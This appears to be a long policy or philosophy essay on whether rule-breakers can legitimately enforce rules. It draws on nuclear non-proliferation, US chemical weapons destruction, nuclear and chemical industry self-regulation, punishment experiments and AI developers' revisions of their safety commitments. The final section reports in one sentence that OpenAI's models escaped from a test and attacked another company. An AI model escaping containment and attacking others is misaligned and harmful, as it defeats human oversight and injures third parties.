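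In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf compared the arguments for and against a link between nuclear disarmament and support for non-proliferation, sorting them by whether they relied on security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but that disarmament would not solve all of the non-proliferation system's problems. According to a Belfer Center summary of his work, most sceptics think there is no link, because other things drive countries to seek nuclear weapons. They point out that large American and Russian cuts produced no noticeable rise in support for non-proliferation. Other sceptics fear that American disarmament would make proliferation worse, because allies that lost confidence in American protection might want nuclear weapons of their own.

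Knopf weighed how plausible the arguments were and what kinds of evidence would test them. *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig 2016) disputes the link on empirical grounds. It argues that security, economic and other political factors drive states' decisions about non-proliferation, and finds that American nuclear policy explains little or nothing about those decisions once these factors are taken into account. *Country Nuclear Arsenal Size Linked to Nonproliferation* (Kuhnheim 2017) re-examines the question with several statistical models, and also describes earlier research as offering little or no evidence that cutting the American arsenal helps non-proliferation.

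These findings are evidence against the idea that smaller arsenals will persuade other countries to do without the bomb, but they are weaker evidence against the complaint about fairness. Arsenal size is a poor measure of good faith, since the United States could retire thousands of obsolete warheads and still refuse to negotiate about the rest. A government's decision to build a bomb also depends mostly on its enemies. Resentment seems more likely to affect the sacrifices a state will make for the treaty, such as giving up trade with a violator or accepting stricter inspections.

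Brazil's 2008 defence strategy, for example, ruled out accepting further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also had enrichment technology to protect, so this position may have served its own interests. At the 2026 conference, however, many states that wanted stronger disarmament commitments still wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's breaches. Slow disarmament had evidently not stopped them from caring about enforcement, though it may have made them less willing to make sacrifices for it.

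### The American chemical stockpile

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids all its members, without exception, to keep chemical weapons. A state that had a stockpile had to declare it, let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check it, and destroy all of it within ten years. The convention also set interim targets of 1 per cent after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. The OPCW's members could extend the final deadline, but not beyond April 2012.

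The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. It asked for the full extension and still missed the 2012 deadline, with about a tenth of the stockpile left. Most of the remainder was at depots in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had opposed incinerators and Congress had told the army to look for other ways to destroy the weapons.

In December 2011 the OPCW's members voted 101 to 1 to let the United States, Russia and Libya finish destroying their chemical weapons after the final deadline. Each had to give a planned completion date, report regularly on its progress and accept visits. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians Iraq had attacked with poison gas in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. The United States named September 2023 as its date and destroyed its last chemical weapon that July, 11 years after the final deadline.

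During those years the United States repeatedly pressed for action against Syria. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syrian forces. Syria then joined the convention, and the Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, after another sarin attack, and attacked again with Britain and France in 2018. In April 2021, when the United States still had chemical weapons at both of its remaining depots, it supported the OPCW members' vote, by 87 to 15, to suspend Syria's voting rights.

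### How much does an inspected delay excuse?

The charge of hypocrisy largely fails here. The United States had declared its stockpile, admitted that it was late in destroying it, and let foreign inspectors watch the destruction. Rossi describes a hypocrite as unwilling to accept blame from others, but the United States had agreed to a procedure for holding it accountable. Syria had also done far worse than miss a deadline. It had used poison gas on people and given inspectors a stockpile declaration with serious gaps.

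Inspection also does much to answer the complaint about trust. Inspectors who have counted the shells can report how many are left, so other states don't have to rely only on a government's promises to disarm. The intermediate targets also helped, because a state that had destroyed nothing after five years would have had to explain itself long before the final deadline.

It is harder to tell whether members enforced the rules fairly. The United States faced no penalty for being 11 years late, while Syria lost its vote for using chemical weapons and failing to declare all of them. The better comparison is with Syria's own delays. In 2013 the other members gave it until the middle of 2014 to get rid of its chemicals, far less time than the United States had. Syria missed several dates for shipping them out but was not suspended for that, and the United States neutralised about 600 tonnes of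 the most dangerous chemicals on an American ship. Members seem to have been somewhat patient with any country that was late, including Libya, which had no power to demand special treatment.

None of this justifies the missile strikes. The Security Council had not authorised them, and a state with no chemical weapons would have had no better legal right to launch such strikes. A verified delay can preserve an enforcer's right to use the convention's procedures, but it gives the enforcer no extra powers outside them. It also does not remove the danger to people living near the late state's weapons. Families in Colorado and Kentucky lived beside chemical munitions for 11 years longer than the convention allowed, partly because they wanted a safer method of destroying them.

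The nuclear states could copy some of this by each declaring how many warheads it has, setting dates for reducing them and letting inspectors from other countries confirm the cuts. This would be harder for them than giving up chemical weapons was for the United States, because they believe their security depends on nuclear weapons, and a state that disarmed first would have to trust the others to follow. Reporting would be an easier first step. The final draft in New York provided for face-to-face discussion of the nuclear states' national reports at the next review conference, in 2031, but the draft was not adopted.

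## Nuclear operators and chemical firms that police one another

The OPCW inspectors who counted American shells had no stockpile of their own. Two American industries also have systems for policing safety, but the firms behind them sometimes break the rules themselves. Companies with nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The chemical industry's main trade association launched its Responsible Care programme ten years later.

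### Inspections, grades and insurance

Utilities backed INPO because they recognised that an accident at one reactor was likely to hurt every company that owned one, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO helped transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling.

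INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work and compare what they do with standards that the utilities helped write. The team may include employees of other utilities. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch in New York state, described a visit in which 20 evaluators spent two weeks following jobs across the site and found five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant already had a grade of 2 on a scale from 1 (the best) to 4, which ran to 5 in the 1980s.

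INPO does not publish the grades it gives nuclear plants, but its president showed them, company by company, at a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive with a bad grade had to sit through this with his peers, whose businesses could be ruined by an accident at his plant.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own jointly, also saw the bad grades. It insured Philadelphia Electric on condition that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's plants. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC does.

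### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant on the Susquehanna River. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining, and told the company's two top executives. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, and its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, that evaluation listed 431 shortcomings. INPO followed up with another visit and more warnings, and in late 1986 the grade improved to 4. The NRC had similar concerns, which its chairman raised privately with Everett that November.

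On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They had reported the operators' behaviour to the company's managers and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. In interviews the company held afterwards, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

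INPO pressed harder after the shutdown. It rated the plant 5 again in September 1987. When the company refused to let INPO see the interviews, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the relevant facts, and the company relented. In January 1988 he wrote to a committee of the company's board that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and that head office was at fault. INPO asked the company to pass his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

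Pate also complained about whom the company had punished for the failure. It had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but apparently nobody at head office. He thought the operators would conclude that they were scapegoats. Like Brook, he was complaining about unfairness, though nobody doubted that the people punished were guilty. Pate accepted their punishment but wanted the company to hold their superiors accountable as well.

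Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert. That August the NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). Three other utilities owed part of the company's fine because they co-owned the plant (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

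The affair is better evidence of INPO's honesty than of its power. INPO judged the plant correctly, but the reactors ran for more than a year after the first rating of 5. The NRC had heard similar reports and had not closed the plant either.

Pate's view of the General Electric engineers is also hard to accept, because it was these outsiders who reported the operators to the regulator. He thought the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the engineers, and he may have been right, but he also warned the company against relying on too many checks outside the normal chain of command.

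### Responsible Care's velvet glove

The chemical industry was trying to save its reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Nash writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

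The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes directed firms to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

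In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

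Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, and so were firms that polluted more than others of their size and type. After 1990 the members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster after the programme began, but the members' rate of improvement did not increase.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not measure accidents, which several of the codes aimed to prevent. Members and non-members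 together cut their toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a smoke screen. When every member displays the same badge, outsiders can't easily tell careful firms from careless ones, so a careless firm may join to escape attention and then make less effort. If so, the programme helped some members pretend to be careful, which is what one tradition means by hypocrisy.

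### What outside certification changed

The association later brought in outside checks. Responding to the research in 2002, its spokesman Terry Yosie said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Writing in the trade press, Basta called the programme's development remarkable because compliance and auditing had become mandatory. King also came to regard the programme more favourably. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report according to which his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

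These judgements that the rules improved do not show that pollution fell faster as a result. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before the change. Testing whether certification worked would require comparing certified firms with similar firms outside the programme, as King and Lenox did for the earlier period. A fall in members' emissions alone would not be enough, because Lenox attributed the whole industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

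### Buchanan and Keohane's tests

The integrity test, which Buchanan and Keohane used to criticise the Oil-for-Food Programme, is one of three they propose:

1. *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution does not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights.
2. *Comparative benefit.* It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching.
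3. *Integrity.* There is no pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and its own procedures or main goals.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it meets and the more fully it meets them. Keohane later adapted the tests to places with weak governments. They also seem to suit industry bodies reasonably well, except that Buchanan and Keohane expect an institution to have the ongoing consent of democratic states, and a trade association has only its members' consent.

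Neither body seems to fail the first test. On the second, the obvious alternative to INPO is leaving everything to the NRC. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) claimed that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants, including some for problems the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. POGO is a watchdog group that was attacking the NRC, but its figures suggest the regulator needed help. It is harder to say how much INPO helped. The whole industry belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the plants might have improved anyway because of the NRC or the shock of Three Mile Island.

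INPO does fairly well on integrity. Its job was to find weaknesses, and it did so at Peach Bottom, repeating its criticisms to executives who did not want to hear them. Responsible Care, at least in its first decade, does worse. The programme promised continuous improvement, but members improved no faster than they had before joining. The association also never used its expulsion policy, although its members included a disproportionate number of heavy polluters. This gap between promise and practice may not be egregious. But Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution should be presumed illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine its own goals, and a programme that shields careless firms from scrutiny would do that.

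They also discuss the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members included notorious abusers of human rights and which Libya chaired in 2003. They treat the UN's failure to fix the commission as a possible sign of incompetence, or of a lack of serious commitment to its purpose. A trade association might have the same problem if the firms furthest behind on safety chose its inspectors.

### How a body can have standing that its members lack

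If a utility with a grade of 4 had publicly condemned Philadelphia Electric for its 5, people would have told it to look after its own reactors. INPO could criticise both companies without inviting that reply.

INPO's permanent staff have no reactors of their own, so "you do it too" does not apply to them. They could still be complicit. If Pate had assured the company that its control room was well run, Everett could have answered that INPO was also involved in the problems there.

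INPO also inspects every plant against the same criteria. Each chief executive sees his own grade on the screen as well as his neighbours', so no one is exempt from criticism. This largely answers the complaint about unfairness, provided that the consequences are also the same for everyone.

Finally, the members expose themselves to the body's judgement. A utility that lets 20 strangers watch its operators for two weeks is submitting to criticism, in Rossi's sense, and not just agreeing with it. Hart's principle of fair play then supports a limited demand that others who benefit from the arrangement accept inspection too, because the utilities have accepted it themselves, even if they have not always met the standards. Their right to demand this does not depend on how safe each member's plant is, so a group of imperfect companies can have a collective standing that none of them has alone.

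In its early years, Responsible Care did little to give firms this kind of standing. Members shared a code, but each assessed its own compliance, so a firm that demanded better behaviour from another had faced little scrutiny itself.

Fair play also has less force against firms that never joined. Nash points out that a firm can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without being a member. On Rawls's version of the principle, such a firm may owe nothing if it merely receives these benefits.

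INPO is also not fully separate from its members. The utilities give it authority to put pressure on them, but they also pay for it and oversee it. If they tired of criticism, they could look for a more agreeable president. Similarly, if Alder helps to choose the panel, this raises the same worry as having Alder's director sit on it.

### Cartels, secrecy and leniency

An association that can punish its members can also use that power to limit competition. Large firms might set standards that small ones can't afford, or punish a troublesome rival. American antitrust law therefore often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another, which partly explains why associations punish their members lightly. King and Lenox conclude that "informed outsiders" may need to administer sanctions, so that no firm can use the sanctions for its own ends.

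This was less of a problem for the utilities, because regulation limited competition between them. A company in another state had little to gain commercially from closing Peach Bottom. Alder and Brook compete for the same customers, as do the AI firms that now hire auditors and evaluators, so they need outsiders more.

INPO has defended its secrecy by arguing that publicity could pressure the NRC to turn INPO's evaluations into regulatory action. Managers might then be less frank with the evaluators. This is a serious argument, but secrecy also disadvantages people outside the industry. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution that persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it should be presumed illegitimate. They compare these outsiders to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic look at it.

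They also ask to whom an institution is accountable. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, and that does not ensure that it considers the people its rules affect. INPO similarly answered to the utilities, and the people living near Peach Bottom could not have known that the plant had received a 5. When Pennsylvania's governor asked the NRC for public hearings in January 1988, the plant had already been shut for ten months.

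The NRC now publishes its own ratings. It placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five categories for 2025, according to *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026). These ratings give residents some of what they need. INPO could probably publish its grades too and still keep its interviews with staff confidential, which is what makes people frank. The union branch in New York posted its plant's grade on its website.

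Leniency is harder to prevent, because a firm that expects its own inspection next year has reason to prefer lenient inspectors. Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, written by a seven-year member of the Public Advisory Panel that the chemical association abolished in 2000, concludes that self-regulation can benefit the public but leaves too much room for abuse.

King and Lenox doubt that INPO could have succeeded without the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. If they mean Peach Bottom, they have the order wrong, because the NRC closed the plant more than nine months before Pate wrote his letter. Their general point still seems right, because an executive who ignored INPO risked a visit from an agency that could close his plant.

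By comparison, expulsion is a weak threat. If the trade association expelled Brook for its missing valve, Brook would lose a badge and perhaps some customers. But the residents would still live beside the tank, and the association would lose its influence over Brook. The residents would be safer if the association reported Brook to a regulator with the power to close the plant.

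## Experiments on free-riders who punish

Responsible Care expelled no members for falling short in its first decade, so it offers little evidence of what happens when firms that neglect a code punish each other for neglecting it. Economists have created a similar situation in the laboratory, with students playing for small sums of money.

### How a free-rider can profit from a fine

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter gave four players 20 tokens each per round. Each player decided how many to keep and put the rest into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If everyone gave everything, each player earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if everyone kept everything. But any one player could earn more by keeping his tokens, because he got back only 0.4 for each token he gave. After seeing what the others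 had given, players could spend tokens to fine them, and each token spent took three from the player fined.

Suppose Ann and Ben give all their tokens, while Carl and Dana give nothing. Carl then spends 4 tokens to fine Dana 12, and in the next round Dana gives all 20 of hers.

| Earnings in tokens | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dana | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine | 16 | 16 | 36 | 36 | 104 |
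| Round in which Carl fines Dana | 16 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 88 |
| Next round, when Dana gives 20 | 24 | 24 | 44 | 24 | 116 |

Carl pays 4 tokens once and then earns 8 more per round than he did at the start, while still contributing nothing. A non-contributor can therefore profit from enforcing a rule that he breaks himself. Ann and Ben also gain 8 per round, and only Dana is worse off.

But the scheme is fragile. Giving 20 tokens costs Dana 12, because she gets 8 of them back. A fine of 12 would leave her as well off as giving, so she has a financial reason to give only if she expects a fine of at least 12 every time she refuses. Carl has no reason to pay for a fine in the last round, and if all the players care only about their own tokens, the threat fails in earlier rounds too. He would also prefer Ann to pay for the fine. Economists call someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to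 others a "second-order free-rider".

### Why free-riders punish

Carl's reason for fining Dana applies only if there is another round. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) removed that reason in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* by having students in Zurich play only once, in groups of three. Each student chose whether to contribute and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings, but could not gain from any improvement in the target's behaviour.

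In one version, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a free-rider or 3⅓ from a contributor. Of the 73 contributors, 50 punished free-riders and only 5 punished other contributors. Of the 47 free-riders, 19 punished other free-riders and 16 punished contributors. In another version, where each token spent removed only one, about 60 per cent of contributors still punished free-riders, but only one of the 46 free-riders punished anyone.

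When a punishment costs the punisher as much as the target, it cannot change the gap between them. Falk and colleagues therefore conclude that the free-riders punished to get further ahead, while the contributors wanted to retaliate for unfair behaviour. This supports Brook's suspicion that Alder reported it to hurt a competitor. It also suggests a test. A firm that would still file the complaint if it had nothing to gain commercially is probably not acting out of spite.

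The conclusion may be slightly too strong. In both versions the students chose their punishments in advance, for each thing the others might do. Another 102 students played the first version but punished after seeing what the others had done. Half of the free-riders then punished other free-riders, and only 17 per cent punished contributors, although punishing contributors cost less. A player who only wanted to get ahead would not have preferred the more expensive target. But there were only 23 free-riders among these students, so the difference may be due to chance.

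A financial interest can distort punishment even when the punisher has not broken the rule. Chen, Lian and Zheng (2023), in *Self-serving reward and punishment*, asked third parties to reward or punish another person's behaviour, and gave them interests that either matched or conflicted with that person's. The third parties' rewards and punishments departed from the level that society considered "legitimate".

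### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. Students in most cities were fairly similar in how they punished people who gave less than they did. They differed far more in what the researchers call antisocial punishment, or punishing someone who gave as much as they did or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat.

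Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. With fines available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish did not significantly raise contributions.

Revenge probably explains much of this antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had fined them, but a free-rider could guess that a contributor had done it and fine contributors in return. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that better courts would have changed how the students played.

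Carl's fine also counts as antisocial punishment, because Dana had given as much as he had. The measure combines attacks on contributors with fines between free-riders, and these probably have very different effects. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have wanted to make the target contribute more. In most cities, players who punished in this way were easier on those who gave more, which fits that explanation. The study is strong evidence against letting free-riders punish contributors, but much weaker evidence about cases like Carl and Dana's.

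### Letting only the better contributor punish

Faillo, Grieco and Zarri (2013), in *Legitimate punishment, feedback, and the enforcement of cooperation*, tested a rule that let players punish only those who had contributed less than they had. In Trento, 168 students played 20 rounds in groups of four. The rule applied in two versions of the game, while in a third anyone could punish anyone.

This is more lenient than a clean-hands rule because a player who gave 5 of 20 tokens could punish one who gave 4. Ray would similarly let a pickpocket hold a murderer to account.

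The rule raised contributions and earnings, but only when players could see what everyone had given. When they saw only the group average and the contributions of players who had given less than they had, they contributed no more than students who played without the rule. Faillo and colleagues suggest that people who have full information can see that the punisher has earned the right to punish, and how much they need to give to avoid punishment.

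The amount of punishment did not differ significantly between the versions. Low contributors gave more after being punished, but only under the rule. Without the rule, about a fifth of all punishment fell on players who had given more than the punisher, and high contributors tended to give less after being punished.

This result doesn't prove that enforcers should have to comply first, because the rule did two things at once. It protected Ann and Ben from free-riders, and it also stopped Carl from fining Dana. All the benefit may have come from protecting Ann and Ben. Testing that would require another version of the experiment, in which anybody may punish but only low contributors can be targets. If that version worked equally well, a trade association could get the same benefit by barring sanctions against compliant firms, and it could go on accepting Alder's complaints about Brook.

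### Models with a place for cheats

Biologists have asked whether a group could rely on people like Carl in the long run. In their models, individuals follow fixed strategies, and the more successful strategies spread.

Eldakar and Wilson (2008), in *Selfishness as second-order altruism*, describe a "selfish punisher", who cheats but also pays to punish other cheats. The argument is roughly this:

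1. Cheats who never punish harm both the altruists and the selfish punishers as they become more common, so both groups gain from keeping them in check.
2. Punishing is costly, and an altruist who punishes has to bear the cost of contributing as well.
3. A selfish punisher has saved the cost of contributing, so he can better afford to punish.
4. His punishment limits the number of other cheats, which lets altruists who never punish survive alongside him.

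Eldakar and Wilson call this a division of labour. The altruists "pay" the selfish punishers by letting them cheat, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers explore altruism's unexpected ally* (2008), and nobody has to both act altruistically and punish cheats. The arrangement works only while cheats who do not punish stay rare enough.

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) report less encouraging results in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*. They simulated a large grid on which each player interacts with four neighbours and tends to copy those who do better. A quarter of the players started with each of four strategies: contributing, contributing while punishing cheats, cheating, and cheating while punishing other cheats. They compare the last group to countries that miss their emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the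 1997 climate treaty, but press others to meet theirs.

These hypocrites usually died out quickly, because they paid for punishing others and also had to pay fines themselves. They survived only in a very small range of conditions:

- Punishing had to be very cheap. In one run where they survived, a punisher paid 1 unit for every 24 that the target lost.
- The fine had to be moderate, since a larger one fell on the hypocrites as well.
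- There had to be contributors nearby who also punished. The hypocrites lived off their contributions and helped them drive out the ordinary cheats.

Hypocrites therefore have different partners in the two models. In Eldakar and Wilson's model, they punish on behalf of altruists who don't punish. In the simulation, they survive only alongside people who both contribute and punish, and in most conditions those people do well without any hypocrites.

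Both results depend on what the models assume about power. In the simulation, hypocrites pay the same fines as other cheats, and these fines, together with the expense of punishing others, eliminated them. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself, and a very large economy can often punish a small one at little expense. A state with both advantages would avoid the fines and much of the expense of punishing, so it might last far longer than the hypocrites did.

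But an arrangement can last without giving the punishers a right to enforce. Denim and Tweed's *Selfishness aids cooperation* (2008), a biology blog post on Eldakar and Wilson's model, compares the model to a feudal society, in which a few enforcers live off everyone else's work and keep them in line. The altruists in the model never agreed to let the punishers cheat in return for punishing others. A town that wanted the same division of labour could pay an inspector a salary and still have a valve on every chlorine tank.

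### Students and governments

The most important difference from the other cases is that the players in these games have promised nothing. A student who keeps his tokens breaks no commitment, except perhaps to an unspoken idea of fairness. The experimenters also avoid moral language. In Zurich and Trento they did not mention "punishment" to the players, so a fine carried no explicit condemnation. The games are therefore better evidence about trust and shared burdens than about standing to blame.

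The experiments also make enforcement unusually simple. Every participant has the same power to punish, and the computer reports contributions accurately, whereas inspectors cannot currently check Iran's uranium. A student in Zurich decided alone and earned about 25 Swiss francs, while a government has to consider its allies and voters.

People may also punish less outside the laboratory. Faillo and colleagues report the philosopher Francesco Guala's objection that studies of tribal societies and shared resources offer little evidence that people give up something of their own to punish one another, as they do in these games. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* makes a similar point and adds that punishers often gain something, such as a good reputation. Carl's motives are therefore more relevant to firms and states, which seldom impose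 sanctions without expecting some advantage.

The experiments show that a free-rider may have a selfish reason to enforce a rule, and that allowing everyone to punish may achieve nothing if people punish those who comply. Anyone designing rules for firms should take both possibilities seriously, but the size of these effects in a student game does not indicate their size in an industry.

### What people think of the punisher

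Punishment often provokes resentment even when the punisher has behaved well. In experiments by the economist Nikos Nikiforakis, players could punish those who had punished them. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 115*, about a quarter of punishments led to retaliation, including many that were fair and proportionate. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports that at three of four field sites, people were more likely to regard someone as selfish if that person had punished them. Brook's managers might therefore have resented a complaint even from a firm with a perfect record, so their resentment alone is weak evidence that Alder did wrong.

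Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017), whose work O'Brien and Whelan cite, studied why bystanders object to hypocrites. They proposed that people take condemnation of a wrong as a sign that the speaker doesn't do it himself. Participants found condemnation more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who directly lied about their own conduct.

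Participants tolerated "honest hypocrites", who had admitted doing what they condemned, but admitting an unrelated wrong did not help. By this reasoning, Alder would have to admit that its own tank has no valve, and admitting that it filed a tax return late would not be enough. A government that concedes only that no country is perfect may gain very little by this.

This fits the idea that hypocrisy is a kind of pretence, but participants were judging individuals in short stories. They had nothing to lose themselves and little reason to doubt the confession.

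Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested the "you did it too" reply in international politics in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024). In their survey experiments, Americans read about US criticism of another country, and some also read a reply that pointed to American misconduct. The reply reduced approval of the criticism and support for punishing the other country, including through sanctions. The effect was larger when the American misconduct was similar and recent. US rebuttals often failed.

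Respondents seem to share the philosophers' view that the two wrongs should be alike. They also gave weight to how recent the American misconduct was, which Fritz and Miller would treat only as evidence of whether a critic still excuses himself. It made little difference which country replied, though Nili thinks a complaint about hypocrisy deserves more attention when it comes from a regime's victims than when it comes from the regime. The reply can evidently work even when the government making it has an obvious interest in changing the subject.

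These answers concern legitimacy only in the descriptive sense, and only among citizens of the enforcing country. UN sanctions on Iran also depend on other governments, which have their own trade and alliances to consider. A survey of Americans doesn't show how much an American lapse would matter to those governments.

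## AI developers that ask for binding rules after missing their own

In the laboratory example, Carl fined Dana while still keeping his own tokens. AI companies that ask for binding rules differ from Carl because the rules would apply to them too. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the most powerful AI models need regulation and independent testing before release, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety promise seven months earlier, and in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

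### Anthropic's promise to stop

In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, because they thought AI needed a more responsible developer. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, calling it "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve over time (Anthropic, 2023).

The framework made conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still summarised its pledge as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The pledge depended on what the model could do, regardless of what other developers did. But Anthropic also warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments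 if other developers did not keep similar ones.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four times it had missed its own requirements in the policy's first year, and its website still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in all four cases. In three of them it also changed the rule it had missed, for instance by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

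Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. It dropped this promise in March 2025, shortly before it fell due, and in May released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said the company had a rigorous process for changing its commitments. Anthropic also said it had defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning tests it originally promised.

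That same May, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. It reasoned that people who wanted help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. That may well be right, but the company judged the change itself, days before the standard first applied to one of its models.

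### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up the promise to hold back unilaterally. It gave its reasons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so Anthropic could not make a strong public case for joint action.
2. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety was slow.
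3. One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

None of these reasons is enough by itself. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertain tests therefore made it harder to persuade other people, but they did not stop Anthropic from keeping its promise. And if adequate safeguards are impossible, the old policy already called for not building the model.

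The case for the change therefore depends on a further argument. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the latest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

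In place of the old pledge, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay if it needs to.
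- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

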